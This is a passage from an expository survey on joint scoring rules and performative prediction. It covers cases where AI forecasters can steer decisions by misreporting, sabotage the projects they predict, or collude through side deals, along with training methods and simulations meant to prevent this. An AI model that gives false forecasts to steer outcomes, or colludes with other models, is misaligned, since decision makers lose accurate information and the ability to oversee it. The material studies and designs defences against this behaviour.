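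Monroe and Waggoner prove that, with two projects, the total benefit approaches the best possible as it grows large compared with any one member's stake. Forecasts are not perfectly honest, but the designer can bring them as close to honest as desired by making the penalties large enough. The drawback is again an occasional bad choice.

A 2009 proposal by Gerardi and colleagues uses the experts' own interests to reward them. With a small probability, the decision maker checks one expert's report against the others and picks an action that this expert wants.

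### Predictors who can change the outcome

In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) warn that a company's internal market on whether a product will ship on time may encourage sabotage, since a predictor who forecasts a delay may be able to cause it.

Joint scores make this problem worse. Suppose both predictors know that solar has a two-thirds chance of profit, and A can secretly ruin it. If A were alone and scored by the quadratic rule, it could raise its expected score from −0.222 to 0 by forecasting failure instead of reporting honestly, and then causing the failure, if the company still built solar. With a joint score, A reports zero for solar, but the company builds it anyway because B honestly reports two thirds. A then ruins the project and gains 0.444 from B's error, twice what it would have gained alone.

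The company could give every predictor a stake in success. A bonus of at least two thirds of a point for a profit would remove A's reason to ruin solar, but the company would have to pay it to everyone who could do the same. More generally, Shi and colleagues found that with n predictors, a mechanism that never rewards harmful actions must in the worst case cost about n times as much as one that sometimes does. A bonus also requires the company to say which outcomes are good, and joint scores were meant to make that unnecessary.

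Interference is less of a worry if it is difficult. Di, Dimitrov and He study two traders who can each affect an event, for example by working hard on a project or by loafing. They find that honest trading is optimal when the difference in cost between these actions is within a suitable range. In the solar example, A would leave the project alone if ruining it cost more than 0.444. A reader raised a similar objection to Hudson about a predictor that bribes a candidate to drop out of an election. Hudson agreed that the incentive exists but replied that a predictive AI model can, by default, only make predictions.

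### Side deals

Predictors might also agree to lie together. If they share the same beliefs, they can't earn anything as a group by lying, so a joint score provides no money for bribes. They would have a reason to collude only if the money came from outside or they had goals of their own.

But if every predictor joins the deal, lying costs the group nothing either. Suppose a turbine maker offers two predictors one dollar if the company builds wind. One exaggerates wind's chance and loses 0.071 on average to the other, who hands it back, and they split the dollar. Any outside payment is enough, however small, if the predictors trust each other to make the transfer. Otherwise, the turbine maker has to cover the liar's full loss.

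An honest third predictor outside the deal makes lying cost the group money. The liar still loses 0.071, but half of this goes to the outsider and the group can't recover it, so the turbine maker would have to offer more than 0.036 to cover the loss. Predictors should also receive a flat fee for taking part, because if the fee depended on what the others reported, they could agree to raise each other's fees.

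Shared goals have the same effect as the turbine maker's money. Hudson and Treutlein warn that two AI models that had learned goals other than a high score might compromise with each other and stop competing.

### Signs that something is wrong

Equally informed predictors who care only about their scores should break even on average, so if one keeps winning, that is a sign that the others know less.

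How quickly the company would notice depends on how much is at stake. In the first example, A's gain of 0.453 from steering would be distinguishable from chance (at two standard errors) after about ten similar decisions. Its honest gain of 0.020 would take about 390 decisions to distinguish.

A winning record does not prove that the winner is steering, since an honest predictor with better information also wins. Testing the rejected action would help, but A's lie was so small that the company would have to take action 1 about 100 times to tell a true chance of 0.6 from the reported 0.5. Comparing B's report on action 2 with the results would be much quicker. The company chose that action because B reported a 0.55 chance of success, but it succeeds only one time in ten. Whether or not A is steering, the company should stop relying on B for actions of that kind.

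A predictor with an outside interest may keep losing, with errors that always favour the same action, whereas the errors of a merely ignorant predictor are more likely to go in both directions. A predictor may be sabotaging projects if it forecasts failure when rivals with a good record predict success, and it keeps turning out to be right, particularly on projects it has access to.

Side deals are the hardest to spot. If all the predictors understate solar by the same amount, their tables agree and their scores are zero, as if they were honest. To guard against this, the company can occasionally build solar anyway. It can also put the same question to a well-informed predictor that has no contact with the others and would score higher by correcting them.

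## Vague actions, self-affecting predictions and long lists of options

The guarantees for joint scores assume that each action has one true distribution, whatever the predictors say about it. This assumption fails in performative prediction, where a prediction changes the probability of the event it describes. In one of Hudson's examples, inflation forecasts change what consumers do and so change inflation. Asking for a separate prediction for each possible reaction can solve the problem, but only if the list of reactions is detailed enough, which may require thousands of entries.

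### A forecast that cannot be right

In Hudson's intensive care example, patients have a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. Suppose the hospital asks a predictor for a single number and gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is over 70%. If the prediction is 90%, the patients receive extra care and 20% of them die, but if it is 20%, they don't receive it and 90% die.

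Let f(p) be the true chance of the event once the predictor has announced p. A fixed point is a forecast for which f(p) = p, so it is still accurate after people have reacted to it. In the hospital example, f(p) is 0.9 for forecasts up to 0.7 and 0.2 for higher ones. Since f(p) never equals p, no honest forecast exists.

The predictor still has a best forecast under the logarithmic rule.

| Forecast | Extra care | True chance of dying | Expected score |
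|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 90% | −1.471 |
| 70% | No | 90% | −0.441 |
| 71% | Yes | 20% | −1.059 |
| 90% | Yes | 20% | −1.863 |

The score is highest at exactly 70%, the closest the predictor can get to 90% without triggering extra care. This forecast is false and causes the most deaths.

Hudson notes that training a model by gradient descent, which adjusts it in small steps, would never produce a stable forecast here. When the forecast is below 70%, the observed deaths would push it up towards 90%, and when it is above 70%, they would push it down towards 20%. If each step is proportional to the error, the forecast hovers around 70% and the patients get extra care about two times in seven.

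The hospital could instead ask for two numbers, the chance of dying with extra care and the chance without it. An honest answer is then possible, 20% and 90%. But a lone predictor still won't give it, because its expected score is −0.500 if it is honest and −0.325 if it steers the hospital away from extra care with a false warning. The hospital also needs something like a joint score to give predictors an incentive to be honest.

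### How far the best-scoring forecast is from the truth

A lone predictor may prefer a false forecast even when an honest one exists. Suppose a magazine's forecast p affects whether a song becomes a hit, and the true chance is 0.56 + 0.2p. The only honest forecast is the fixed point, 0.7, which has an expected score of −0.21 under the quadratic rule. If the magazine reports 0.767 instead, the chance rises to 0.713 and the expected score rises to −0.207, because the outcome becomes easier to predict and this outweighs the penalty for the slightly wrong forecast.

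Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that no strictly proper rule guarantees that the best-scoring forecast is a fixed point, meaning a forecast that is accurate once people have reacted to it. For any such rule and any fixed point that gives every outcome some chance, people could react in a way that makes it the only fixed point and still gives another forecast a higher expected score. The proof uses a reaction that makes every forecast come nearly true. Suppose the fixed point is a 0.7 chance of some event. If every forecast came true exactly, the predictor could choose the event's probability, and some other probability would give it a higher expected score than 0.7. Moving the resulting probabilities slightly towards 0.7 makes 0.7 the only fixed point but barely changes the scores, so the other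 forecast still scores higher.

The problem is also common. If the reaction is drawn at random from a sufficiently smooth family, the probability that such a fixed point has the highest expected score is zero.

The size of the error depends on how much influence the forecast has and on the shape of the scoring rule. For a yes-or-no event, if G is the honest curve, the expected score of a forecast p is G(p) + G′(p)(f(p) − p). At the best forecast, unless it is 0 or 1, the slope of this expression is zero, which gives

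p − f(p) = f′(p) × G′(p) / G″(p).

Here f′(p) is the rate at which the true chance changes with the forecast, and G″(p) is how sharply the honest curve bends. Under the quadratic rule, the right-hand side is f′(p) × (p − 0.5), which for the song is 0.2 × 0.267 = 0.053. If the true chance never moves by more than L points when the forecast moves by one point, the predictor's error is at most L/2.

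For m outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues measure the error as the straight-line distance between the reported and true lists of probabilities. Under the quadratic rule it is at most

L × √((m − 1)/m).

If L is below 1, there is only one fixed point, and its distance from the forecast is at most this amount divided by 1 − L. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes and randomly generated reactions, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 from the truth and 0.15 from the fixed point. The bounds based on L alone were usually well above the actual errors.

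With two outcomes, a designer can make the error as small as desired by choosing a curve with a small G′/G″. For G(p) = e^(Kp), this ratio is 1/K everywhere, so K = 20 cuts the error in the song forecast to 0.01. But a misreport of a given size lowers the expected score about nine million times as much when the true chance is 0.9 as when it is 0.1. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with a very small error has this kind of imbalance. With three outcomes, no rule can make the error arbitrarily small for a given L.

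Even a predictor restricted to honest forecasts may have several to choose from. In another example from the same paper, a newspaper's AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money after seeing the forecast. The chance of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all fixed points. Under the quadratic rule, the predictor does best by announcing that a run is certain. This raises the true chance to 94.6% and earns an expected −0.054, whereas honest forecasts of 10% and 90% each earn −0.09. If the newspaper had announced 10%, the bank would probably have survived.

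Oesterheld and colleagues suggest training predictors to match the public's reaction without trying to shape it. Suppose the newspaper publishes a forecast many times, counts how often a run follows and uses that frequency as its next forecast. This procedure leads to an honest forecast, but the starting point determines which one. Forecasts that start at 50% fall to 10%, and forecasts that start at 70% rise to 90%.

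### What separate predictions repair

Boeken and colleagues use a simplified Covid-19 example to show how conditional predictions help. Policy makers impose social distancing if the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above one half, and distancing always prevents the outbreak. No single forecast can be right, but the forecaster can correctly predict many cases without distancing and few with it, because the forecast affects the number of cases only through the policy.

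A correct table now exists, but the predictor may still have a reason to report a false one. Boeken and colleagues prove that if the decision maker may react to predictions in any way, ordinary proper scores can reward lying even about the action taken. Suppose one action is easy to predict, and the decision maker takes it only after a slightly false report about it. A predictor who makes that report loses a little accuracy but is scored on an easier prediction, so its expected score can be higher than if it had been honest.

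Their positive results each require an extra condition. One result assumes that the decision maker picks the action with the highest predicted average value, and knows that the average values of any two actions differ by more than Δ. The decision maker can then pay the predictor the value of the outcome plus Δ times an accuracy score between 0 and 1. The payment for accuracy is at most Δ, which is too small to make a worse action worthwhile, but it rewards an honest forecast for the best one.

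In the hospital example, survival could be worth 1 and death 0, with Δ = 0.5 and an accuracy score of 1 minus the squared error. An expert then earns an average of 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.84 = 1.22 by being honest and 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.91 = 0.555 by steering the hospital away from extra care. With more than two outcomes, this payment can reward honesty about the whole distribution for the chosen action. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved this impossible for a single expert, but their proof relies on actions that can be arbitrarily close in value, which the gap in value between actions rules out here.

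Another result uses the estimated error of the forecast as a penalty, and it requires at least two observed outcomes for each action taken. If n patients receive the same treatment, a share s of them die and the forecast was p, the estimate for the quadratic rule is

(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

Suppose the forecast with extra care is 0.2, and 5 of 20 patients die. The estimate is 0.0025 − 0.0099 = −0.0074. A single estimate can be negative, but the average equals the true squared error. The predictor therefore gains nothing by steering the hospital towards an easier forecast, but it isn't penalised for steering either. It can falsely claim that 95% of patients would die with extra care, honestly report 90% without it, and still expect an error of zero. With two predictors and the joint score, a rival would gain by correcting the false claim.

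### A restaurant but no dish

Conditional predictions remove performativity only if the description of each action covers everything the forecast could still influence. Hudson's example is a diner who asks for predictions about nearby restaurants but doesn't say what she would order at each one. A forecast that she won't enjoy her meal may lead her to order something cheap, which she then doesn't enjoy.

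Suppose she has a 0.7 chance of enjoying the special at the trattoria and a 0.1 chance of enjoying the soup. She orders the special if the average forecast for the trattoria is at least 0.6, and the soup otherwise. At the café she always has the omelette, which she has a 0.5 chance of enjoying. For the trattoria, forecasts of 0.1 and 0.7 are both fixed points, so the action "go to the trattoria" has no single true distribution.

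This can defeat even the joint score. Suppose two predictors each report 0.1 for the trattoria and 0.5 for the café, and the diner uses the optimistic-max rule, so she goes to the café. If one predictor raises its report for the trattoria to 0.7, she goes there instead, but the average forecast is only 0.4, so she orders the soup and that predictor loses 0.36 under the quadratic rule. Even a report of 1 would raise the average to only 0.55. Neither predictor can gain by changing its report, so the diner has the omelette and misses the special.

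If she lists the soup, the special and the omelette as three separate actions, the forecast can no longer change what any of them means, so the usual guarantee applies and she gets the special in every equilibrium.

A list of dishes might still not be enough, because praise for the special could raise her expectations so much that she enjoys it less, and no choice of dish would remove that effect. But a small remaining influence reduces accuracy only slightly. If moving the forecast by one percentage point moves her chance of enjoying the dish by at most 0.02 percentage points, a lone predictor scored by the quadratic rule will be off by at most one percentage point for the dish she orders.

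### Halving the list

Every added detail multiplies the number of actions. Ten yes-or-no details produce 1,024 combinations, and few people would read two predictors' forecasts for all of them. Hudson's solution is a binary search, which repeatedly discards half the list:

1. Split the remaining actions into two halves, A₁ and A₂.
2. Ask the predictors what will happen if the decision maker chooses from A₁, and what will happen if it chooses from A₂.
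3. Apply the decision rule to these two sets of predictions and keep the half it selects.
4. Repeat until one action remains.

Both the conference paper and Hudson's preprint misprint the third step. They write the decision rule as D((p_A₂, p_A₂)), which compares the second half with itself, instead of D((p_A₁, p_A₂)).

Each comparison halves the list, so 1,024 actions are reduced to one after ten comparisons, and a million after twenty. The number of comparisons grows with the logarithm of the list's length. The decision maker reads far fewer forecasts, but the predictors still need to know which action in each half is best.

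Because the later rounds settle what "something from A₁" means, it is safe to use half of the list as an option here, even though it looks like another vague action that could mean any of 512 things. Suppose the café also sells a sandwich that the diner has a 0.4 chance of enjoying, and she first compares the two restaurants.

If she has chosen the trattoria, she compares the soup with the special in the last round, and the guarantee for two ordinary actions implies that she will order the special. By the same argument, she will order the omelette if she has chosen the café. In the first round, everyone can therefore work out that the trattoria means a 0.7 chance and the café a 0.5 chance. These chances don't depend on what anyone says in the first round, so the guarantee applies there too, and she chooses the trattoria. With a longer list, the same reasoning works backwards from the last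 round, one round at a time, and each half can be treated as if it were the best action in it.

For this to work, the predictors must have no other reason to prefer one half. Hudson therefore sets the extra payment h to zero. Suppose the decision maker had three actions to choose from and paid every predictor five dollars per comparison. Choosing the half with two actions would lead to another comparison, so each predictor would earn five dollars more than if the decision maker chose the half with one action and ended the search. A flat fee for the whole search avoids this incentive.

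The scores from earlier rounds can also create such a reason. Suppose there are eight dishes, the last pair is the soup and the special, and the diner adds up the joint quadratic scores from all three rounds. In the first two rounds, one predictor reports 0.1 for the half that contains the special. Its rival honestly reports 0.7, so the diner keeps that half. In the last round, the first predictor reports just over 0.7 for the soup, and the diner orders the soup.

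That last report lowers the first predictor's score by slightly more than 0.36. But the diner now has only a 0.1 chance of enjoying her lunch, so the rival's two earlier forecasts of 0.7 were wrong, and the first predictor gains 0.36 from each. Its net gain is about 0.36, so honesty in every round isn't a best response to an honest rival. With ten rounds, the gains from nine earlier forecasts could offset the loss from one lie.

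The decision maker can prevent this by using a new pair of predictors in each round and scoring each pair only on its own round. The predictors in the last round then have no stake in earlier forecasts, so the argument that works backwards from the last round holds. Hiring new human experts for every round would be expensive, but using new copies of an AI model would be easy, provided each copy cares only about its own score.

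### Starting from a guess

Hudson also shows that a good predictor can reduce the search to a single comparison. The decision maker first asks one predictor which action will eventually be taken, and scores the answer with an ordinary proper scoring rule. The decision maker then splits the list into the named action and everything else, and asks the competing predictors to compare the two. If the named action is a*, it looks better than any other action on the list, and the decision maker can stop searching.

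The predictor that names the action is making an unconditional forecast about a choice it might influence. This doesn't bring back the original problem if the decision maker would keep searching whenever "everything else" looked better. The search would then end at a* whatever action the predictor named, so naming a* is the only forecast that comes true.

That promise to keep searching is essential. Suppose that, without it, the decision maker would respond to rejecting the named project by picking at random from the others, and that three projects have chances of success of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. If the predictor names the 0.5 project, the other two average only 0.35, so the decision maker takes the 0.5 project and the forecast comes true. The predictor would do equally well by naming the 0.6 project, so it has no reason to prefer the best one.

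The predictor must also know the decision maker's preferences, because a* depends on them as well as on the facts. The competing predictors need to know less about those preferences, since they can safely report honest distributions without working out which distribution the decision maker will like best.

A wrong guess adds time but doesn't lead to a wrong choice. With 1,024 actions, the decision maker would reject the named action and search the other 1,023, which takes ten more comparisons. If the predictor were right nine times in ten, the decision maker would need two comparisons on average. One comparison is guaranteed to be enough only if the predictor is always right.

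### Joint scores for a single forecast

Sometimes nobody can list the possible reactions, as when the newspaper would need a separate forecast for everything that thousands of depositors might do. Hudson has therefore also studied joint scores for unconditional forecasts. One predictor, chosen in advance, publishes its forecast. The others see it and submit their own, which stay secret until the outcome is known.

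Only the first predictor's published forecast affects the outcome. The other predictors know how people will react to it, so they do best by reporting the true chance of the outcome given that reaction. Their expected errors are then zero, so the first predictor's expected joint score is minus its own error. If any fixed point exists, meaning a forecast that is accurate once published, the first predictor does best by publishing one, and the others then report the same forecast.

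Every fixed point gives every predictor an expected score of zero, so no predictor has an incentive to choose one fixed point over another. In the bank example, the first predictor no longer has a reason to announce that a run is certain, and it could equally well publish 10%, 60% or 90%.

The newspaper must choose the first predictor before anyone reports. Suppose instead that two predictors submit forecasts at the same time and the newspaper publishes one at random. If both say 10%, either can gain by switching to 80%. When the newspaper publishes the 80%, the chance of a run rises to 82.1% and the rival is badly wrong. When it publishes the 10%, the predictor that switched is wrong, but by slightly less than the rival was in the first case. Under the joint quadratic score, the predictor that switched gains about 0.015 on average, so the honest forecast of 10% is no longer an equilibrium.

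*Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2026) cites clinical research by van Amsterdam and colleagues showing that even a correct forecast can do harm if it leads to a bad action. Suppose a hospital with few beds reserves extra care for patients whose predicted chance of dying is below 70%. Of the patients in Hudson's example, 90% die without extra care and 20% die with it, so a forecast of 90% and a forecast of 20% would each be correct. A lone predictor scored by the logarithmic rule prefers the 90% forecast, which has an expected score of −0.325 against −0.500. Under the joint score both forecasts earn zero, so the predictors have no reason to favour or avoid the one that leads to more deaths.

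The hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70% has no fixed point, and the joint score doesn't help. The first predictor again does best by publishing 70%, so the hospital withholds extra care and 90% of the patients die.

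## Training a model to predict under a joint score

The results so far assume that predictors maximise their expected scores, but training an AI model can't guarantee that it will. A joint score that works in theory could still fail if training produces a model that optimises for something else.

The question is becoming practical. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), five leading language models predicted how proposed changes to a machine-learning system would affect its performance. The predictions of the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, accounted for about half of the variation in the results. Better forecasts would let a laboratory skip unpromising experiments, but it would then never find out whether the forecasts that ruled them out were right. *GPU Forecasters* (2026) trained a model to predict how much faster a rewritten program will run, as a substitute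 for measuring the speedup.

Hudson describes another use, in which one model proposes actions and learns from a second model's forecasts of their results. If the second model used its forecasts to steer the choice of action, the first would learn to propose actions that are easy to predict instead of good ones.

### How a model could come to steer

Most forecasting models learn from past events, which their predictions can't influence. Such training doesn't reward steering directly, but Hudson lists four ways it could still arise:

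- A model may learn to search, comparing possible predictions and choosing the one with the highest expected score. Hudson considers this the likeliest route and the most dangerous.
- Developers or markets may keep the models that score best, and some of those may steer.
- A model may learn from past events to pursue a high score, and keep pursuing it after release, when its predictions do affect what happens.
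- Developers may build powerful models by methods that don't adjust them in small steps.

Othman and Sandholm's example shows why the route matters. Action 1 has a 0.5 chance of success and action 2 has 0.25. Suppose the decision maker uses a softmax rule, which gives every action some chance but favours those with better reports. If the reports are r₁ and r₂, it takes action 1 with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−20(r₁ − r₂))).

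With honest reports, that happens 99.3% of the time. When a lone model is scored by the logarithmic rule and r₂ is held at 0.25, training in small steps from an honest start lowers r₁ only to about 0.495. A model that could compare all possible reports would set r₁ to about 0.02, which makes the decision maker take action 2 almost every time and raises the expected score from −0.692 to −0.576. Small steps from an honest start don't reach 0.02 because the reports in between score worse, but they do reach it if r₁ starts below about 0.32. A developer who trains many models from random starting points and keeps the best scorer will therefore probably keep one that reports about 0.02.

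Selecting the top scorer can reward gambles over accuracy even when no decision depends on the forecasts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) quotes the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who chose answers to maximise the chance of winning instead of the accuracy of each one. Developers who keep only the top-scoring model may favour the same kind of gamble, and using a joint score doesn't prevent this.

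Training on past data is risky because the model can't influence the events it predicts. A model that reports what the evidence suggests and one that does whatever raises its score make the same predictions about such events, so a developer can't tell from the scores which kind of model training has produced.

Training no longer relies only on past events. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that trains a model day by day on questions about future events, with the quadratic score as the reward. This is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different answers and becomes more likely to give those that earn high rewards. If people acted on the forecasts during such training, a false report that led them to an action with a more predictable outcome would earn a higher reward, and the training would reinforce it even if nobody intended this. *Statistical Inference under Performativity*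 (2026) describes a related loop, in which language models influence the data that developers later use to retrain them.

### Hudson's simulation

Hudson tested joint scores on neural networks in an invented decision problem with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A separate network with random parameters determined the true probability of each outcome under each action. The decision maker had a randomly generated utility function, judged each action by the most favourable prediction and chose by softmax.

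The models learn by the logarithmic rule, and Hudson deliberately lets the training take account of how each prediction affects the choice. Let d(a) be the probability that the decision maker takes action a, and S₁(a) the model's expected score if it does. The model's overall expected score is Σ d(a) S₁(a), and a small change in its predictions changes this by

Σ d(a) × (change in S₁(a)) + Σ S₁(a) × (change in d(a)).

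The first sum rewards accuracy. The second rewards steering towards actions with high scores.

Under a joint score, S₁(a) − S₂(a) replaces S₁(a), where S₂(a) is the opponent's expected score. Training treats the opponent's predictions as fixed. Hudson tried two kinds of opponent. One is an exact copy of the model. Its predictions are identical, so the difference in scores is zero for every action and the steering sum disappears. The other uses dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network. Two different dropout patterns turn one model into two versions that disagree slightly, and each version trains against the other. Hudson applied dropout in every run so that the runs would differ only in their scoring.

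| Training | Accuracy on the chosen action | Accuracy across all actions | Decision maker's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | Rises the most | Rises at first, then falls sharply | Levels off early, at a lower level |
| Joint score, exact copy | Rises | Rises | Keeps rising |
| Joint score, two dropout versions | Rises | Rises | Keeps rising |

Hudson presents the results as curves and gives no numbers in the text. The differences between the joint scores and no intervention are statistically significant for both accuracy and utility, and the two joint scores perform very similarly. Under both scores, the models are slightly more accurate about the chosen action than about the rest. Hudson explains that actions with high utility tend to have more extreme distributions, which earn higher scores.

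### Removing steering already learned

In a second experiment, Hudson started with a model that had already learned to steer and compared three ways of retraining it. Two used the joint scores. The third, called a stop-gradient, used the ordinary score but left out the steering sum, which made it similar to training on historical data. Treutlein and Hudson had earlier studied this kind of training in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, for single forecasts that affect their own outcomes.

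The exact copy and the stop-gradient gave almost the same results, as expected from the formula, because both leave only the accuracy sum. The two dropout versions removed steering faster, reached higher accuracy and gave the decision maker more utility.

Hudson offers two guesses at the reason. The 2024 preprint suggests that the decision maker tried a wider range of actions during training. The conference paper suggests that small disagreements between dropout versions help a stuck model, because the more accurate version gains if the decision maker takes the action they disagree on. In the example with r₁ = 0.02, a model can get stuck because the decision maker takes action 1 only 1% of the time, so the accuracy sum barely corrects the report. If one dropout version reports 0.02 and the other 0.04, the second version's expected score on action 1 is higher by 0.34, so the steering sum pushes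 its report up. The optimistic rule ignores the lower report, so the first version can't counteract this.

The two guesses are compatible, but the evidence that disagreement helps is weak. The stop-gradient version and the exact copy train almost identically, yet the dropout versions significantly outperformed only the stop-gradient version.

Hudson also repeated the experiments with averaged predictions, the quadratic rule, more than two predictors, and models first trained on historical data. In another check, the decision maker never took an action with below-median expected utility. None of these changes made a major difference. The last check matters most because Chen and colleagues' method of dividing scores by probabilities wouldn't work if half the actions had no chance of being taken. Under a softmax rule, which gives every action some chance, that method should also stop a lone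 model from steering the decision.

Because Hudson built the steering incentive into the training, the simulation can't show how readily a model would find that incentive through search or selection. The simulation also gives a developer little reason to prefer a joint score to a stop-gradient, which is simpler and does as well as an exact copy. A joint score should have the advantage when the model itself searches for the highest-scoring prediction, since a stop-gradient only changes how training adjusts the model, but Hudson's networks didn't search this way. Hudson doubts that tests on current models would reveal much about more goal-directed ones, but has suggested selecting among many models to see whether steering appears, then using their forecasts to train another model.

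### Using copies of one model

Joint scores require predictors with the same knowledge, and the easiest way to get such predictors is to copy one model. Using two dropout patterns also avoids having to train a second model, as Hudson notes on the project's Manifund funding page, *Avoiding incentives for performative prediction in AI*.

Each copy must treat the other's report as fixed, even though both will give the same answer. This means reasoning causally, judging a report only by what it causes. A copy that expects the other to match its report expects a score of zero whatever it reports, so any slight preference among the actions would determine its report.

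Hudson's training method builds in causal reasoning by treating the opponent's predictions as constants. Otherwise, the scores of two exact copies would cancel no matter what the model predicted, and the model would learn nothing. But this only controls how training adjusts the model. When a capable model chooses a prediction, it might still reason that its copy will make the same one.

Giving the copies slightly different inputs makes their answers less alike. One reader of Hudson's early work suggested taking a list of 1,000 film ratings and changing ten of them at random, separately for each copy. Neither copy would then have a lasting advantage. But when two actions look almost equally good, a tiny change in a prediction can switch the choice, and a model that expects this may distort its predictions to allow for it.

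If separately trained models differ in skill, the steering sum pushes the stronger one towards actions that the weaker one predicts badly. Training may correct this, because the decision maker takes those actions more often and the weaker model learns from the outcomes. This correction can't happen if the weaker model no longer learns, for example because it is an older saved version.

If models had learned other goals and agreed to stop competing, the agreement would be hard to maintain during training, because each training update favours a copy that breaks it. It would be easier to maintain after training. Developers could include many decisions in the training, with simple AI systems making the choices instead of people, but a model might learn to be honest only in decisions that resemble those in training.

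### Language models trained on proper scores

Developers now often use proper scores to train language models to forecast. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket, with the quadratic score as the reward. On new questions from one benchmark, its average penalty fell from 0.731 to 0.626. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes similar gains in accuracy and calibration from other projects. These forecasts didn't decide what was done, so the gains don't show whether the models would stay honest if their forecasts did.

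The training method still matters with a joint score. A common method generates a group of answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Ye and colleagues show that the division can remove a proper score's incentive for honesty. Suppose the true chance of an event is 0.7 and a model's answers cluster tightly around that figure. Under the quadratic rule, their formula implies that training pushes the answers towards about 0.84, and further as they rise. With a joint score for two predictors, the division would turn any difference in scores into plus one for the better predictor and minus one for the worse, which rewards winning and so encourages exaggeration.

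Subtracting the group's average score works as a joint score only if all the answers feed into the same decision. Suppose a group contains two answers to Othman and Sandholm's example, an honest one and a false one that reports 0.2 for action 1. If each answer leads to its own decision, the honest answer has an expected score of −0.693 and the false one −0.562, which puts the false one 0.065 above the average. If the decision maker instead uses the more optimistic report for each action, and so takes action 1, the honest answer's expected score is 0.112 above the average.

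Some language models already face a version of the steering problem, because they choose an answer as well as stating their confidence in it. Under the quadratic rule alone, a model would do best to give an answer that is certain to be wrong and report zero confidence in it. Its expected score would be 0, compared with −0.16 for an honest guess with a 0.2 chance of being right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds a reward for being correct. If that reward is 1, an honest answer with chance p of being right earns p² on average, as under Othman and Sandholm's asymmetric rule. This method rewards the outcome itself, which is practical here because "correct" is easy to define.

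In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), a model trained only on a version of the quadratic score answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of samples. Adding a reward for accuracy cut this to about 4%. According to the paper, correct guesses made with low confidence earned too little reward for the model to keep trying them. So the cause may be a failure to explore rather than a learned preference for what is easy to predict, though the effect was the same.

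Random choice can also be used in training. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a method for cases where only the chosen option reveals whether it was right, such as sending a message to one of several departments. The model gives each option a probability, and the system draws one option using those probabilities. The reward is 1 if the option is right and 0 if it is wrong, minus the probability the model gave it. On average, the resulting adjustment to the model points in the same direction as training on the quadratic score with every answer visible. This is because the adjustment divides by the probability of the option drawn, as in Chen and colleagues' method. Like that method, it has to try bad options sometimes.

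*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* tests a single model whose reports affect whether an overseer approves its actions. The model generated several answers at a time, and the experimenters kept the one with the highest payoff, which combined a quadratic score with a reward for approval. Across 540 configurations, this selection inflated stated confidence as the theory predicted, and the result held in two other model families. As in Hudson's simulation, the experimenters had built in the incentive to misreport.

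The proposed remedy is to have a separate critic report the confidence and gain nothing from an action's approval. This works if every report is scored against an outcome. If the critic were scored only on approved actions, it would still have a reason to get the most predictable ones approved.

Other projects make language models compete or check each other. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) combines models' forecasts through bets. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) trains models by peer prediction, which scores answers against other models' answers instead of the truth. Its basic guarantee of honesty, much like that of joint scores, requires the models to start from the same beliefs, although the paper shows that a large and varied group of models can make up for differences in those beliefs. Neither project uses the models' answers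 to choose an action, so the answers don't affect which forecasts can be tested against an outcome. Hudson's simulation still appears to be the only experiment that trains models under a joint score while their predictions guide a decision.
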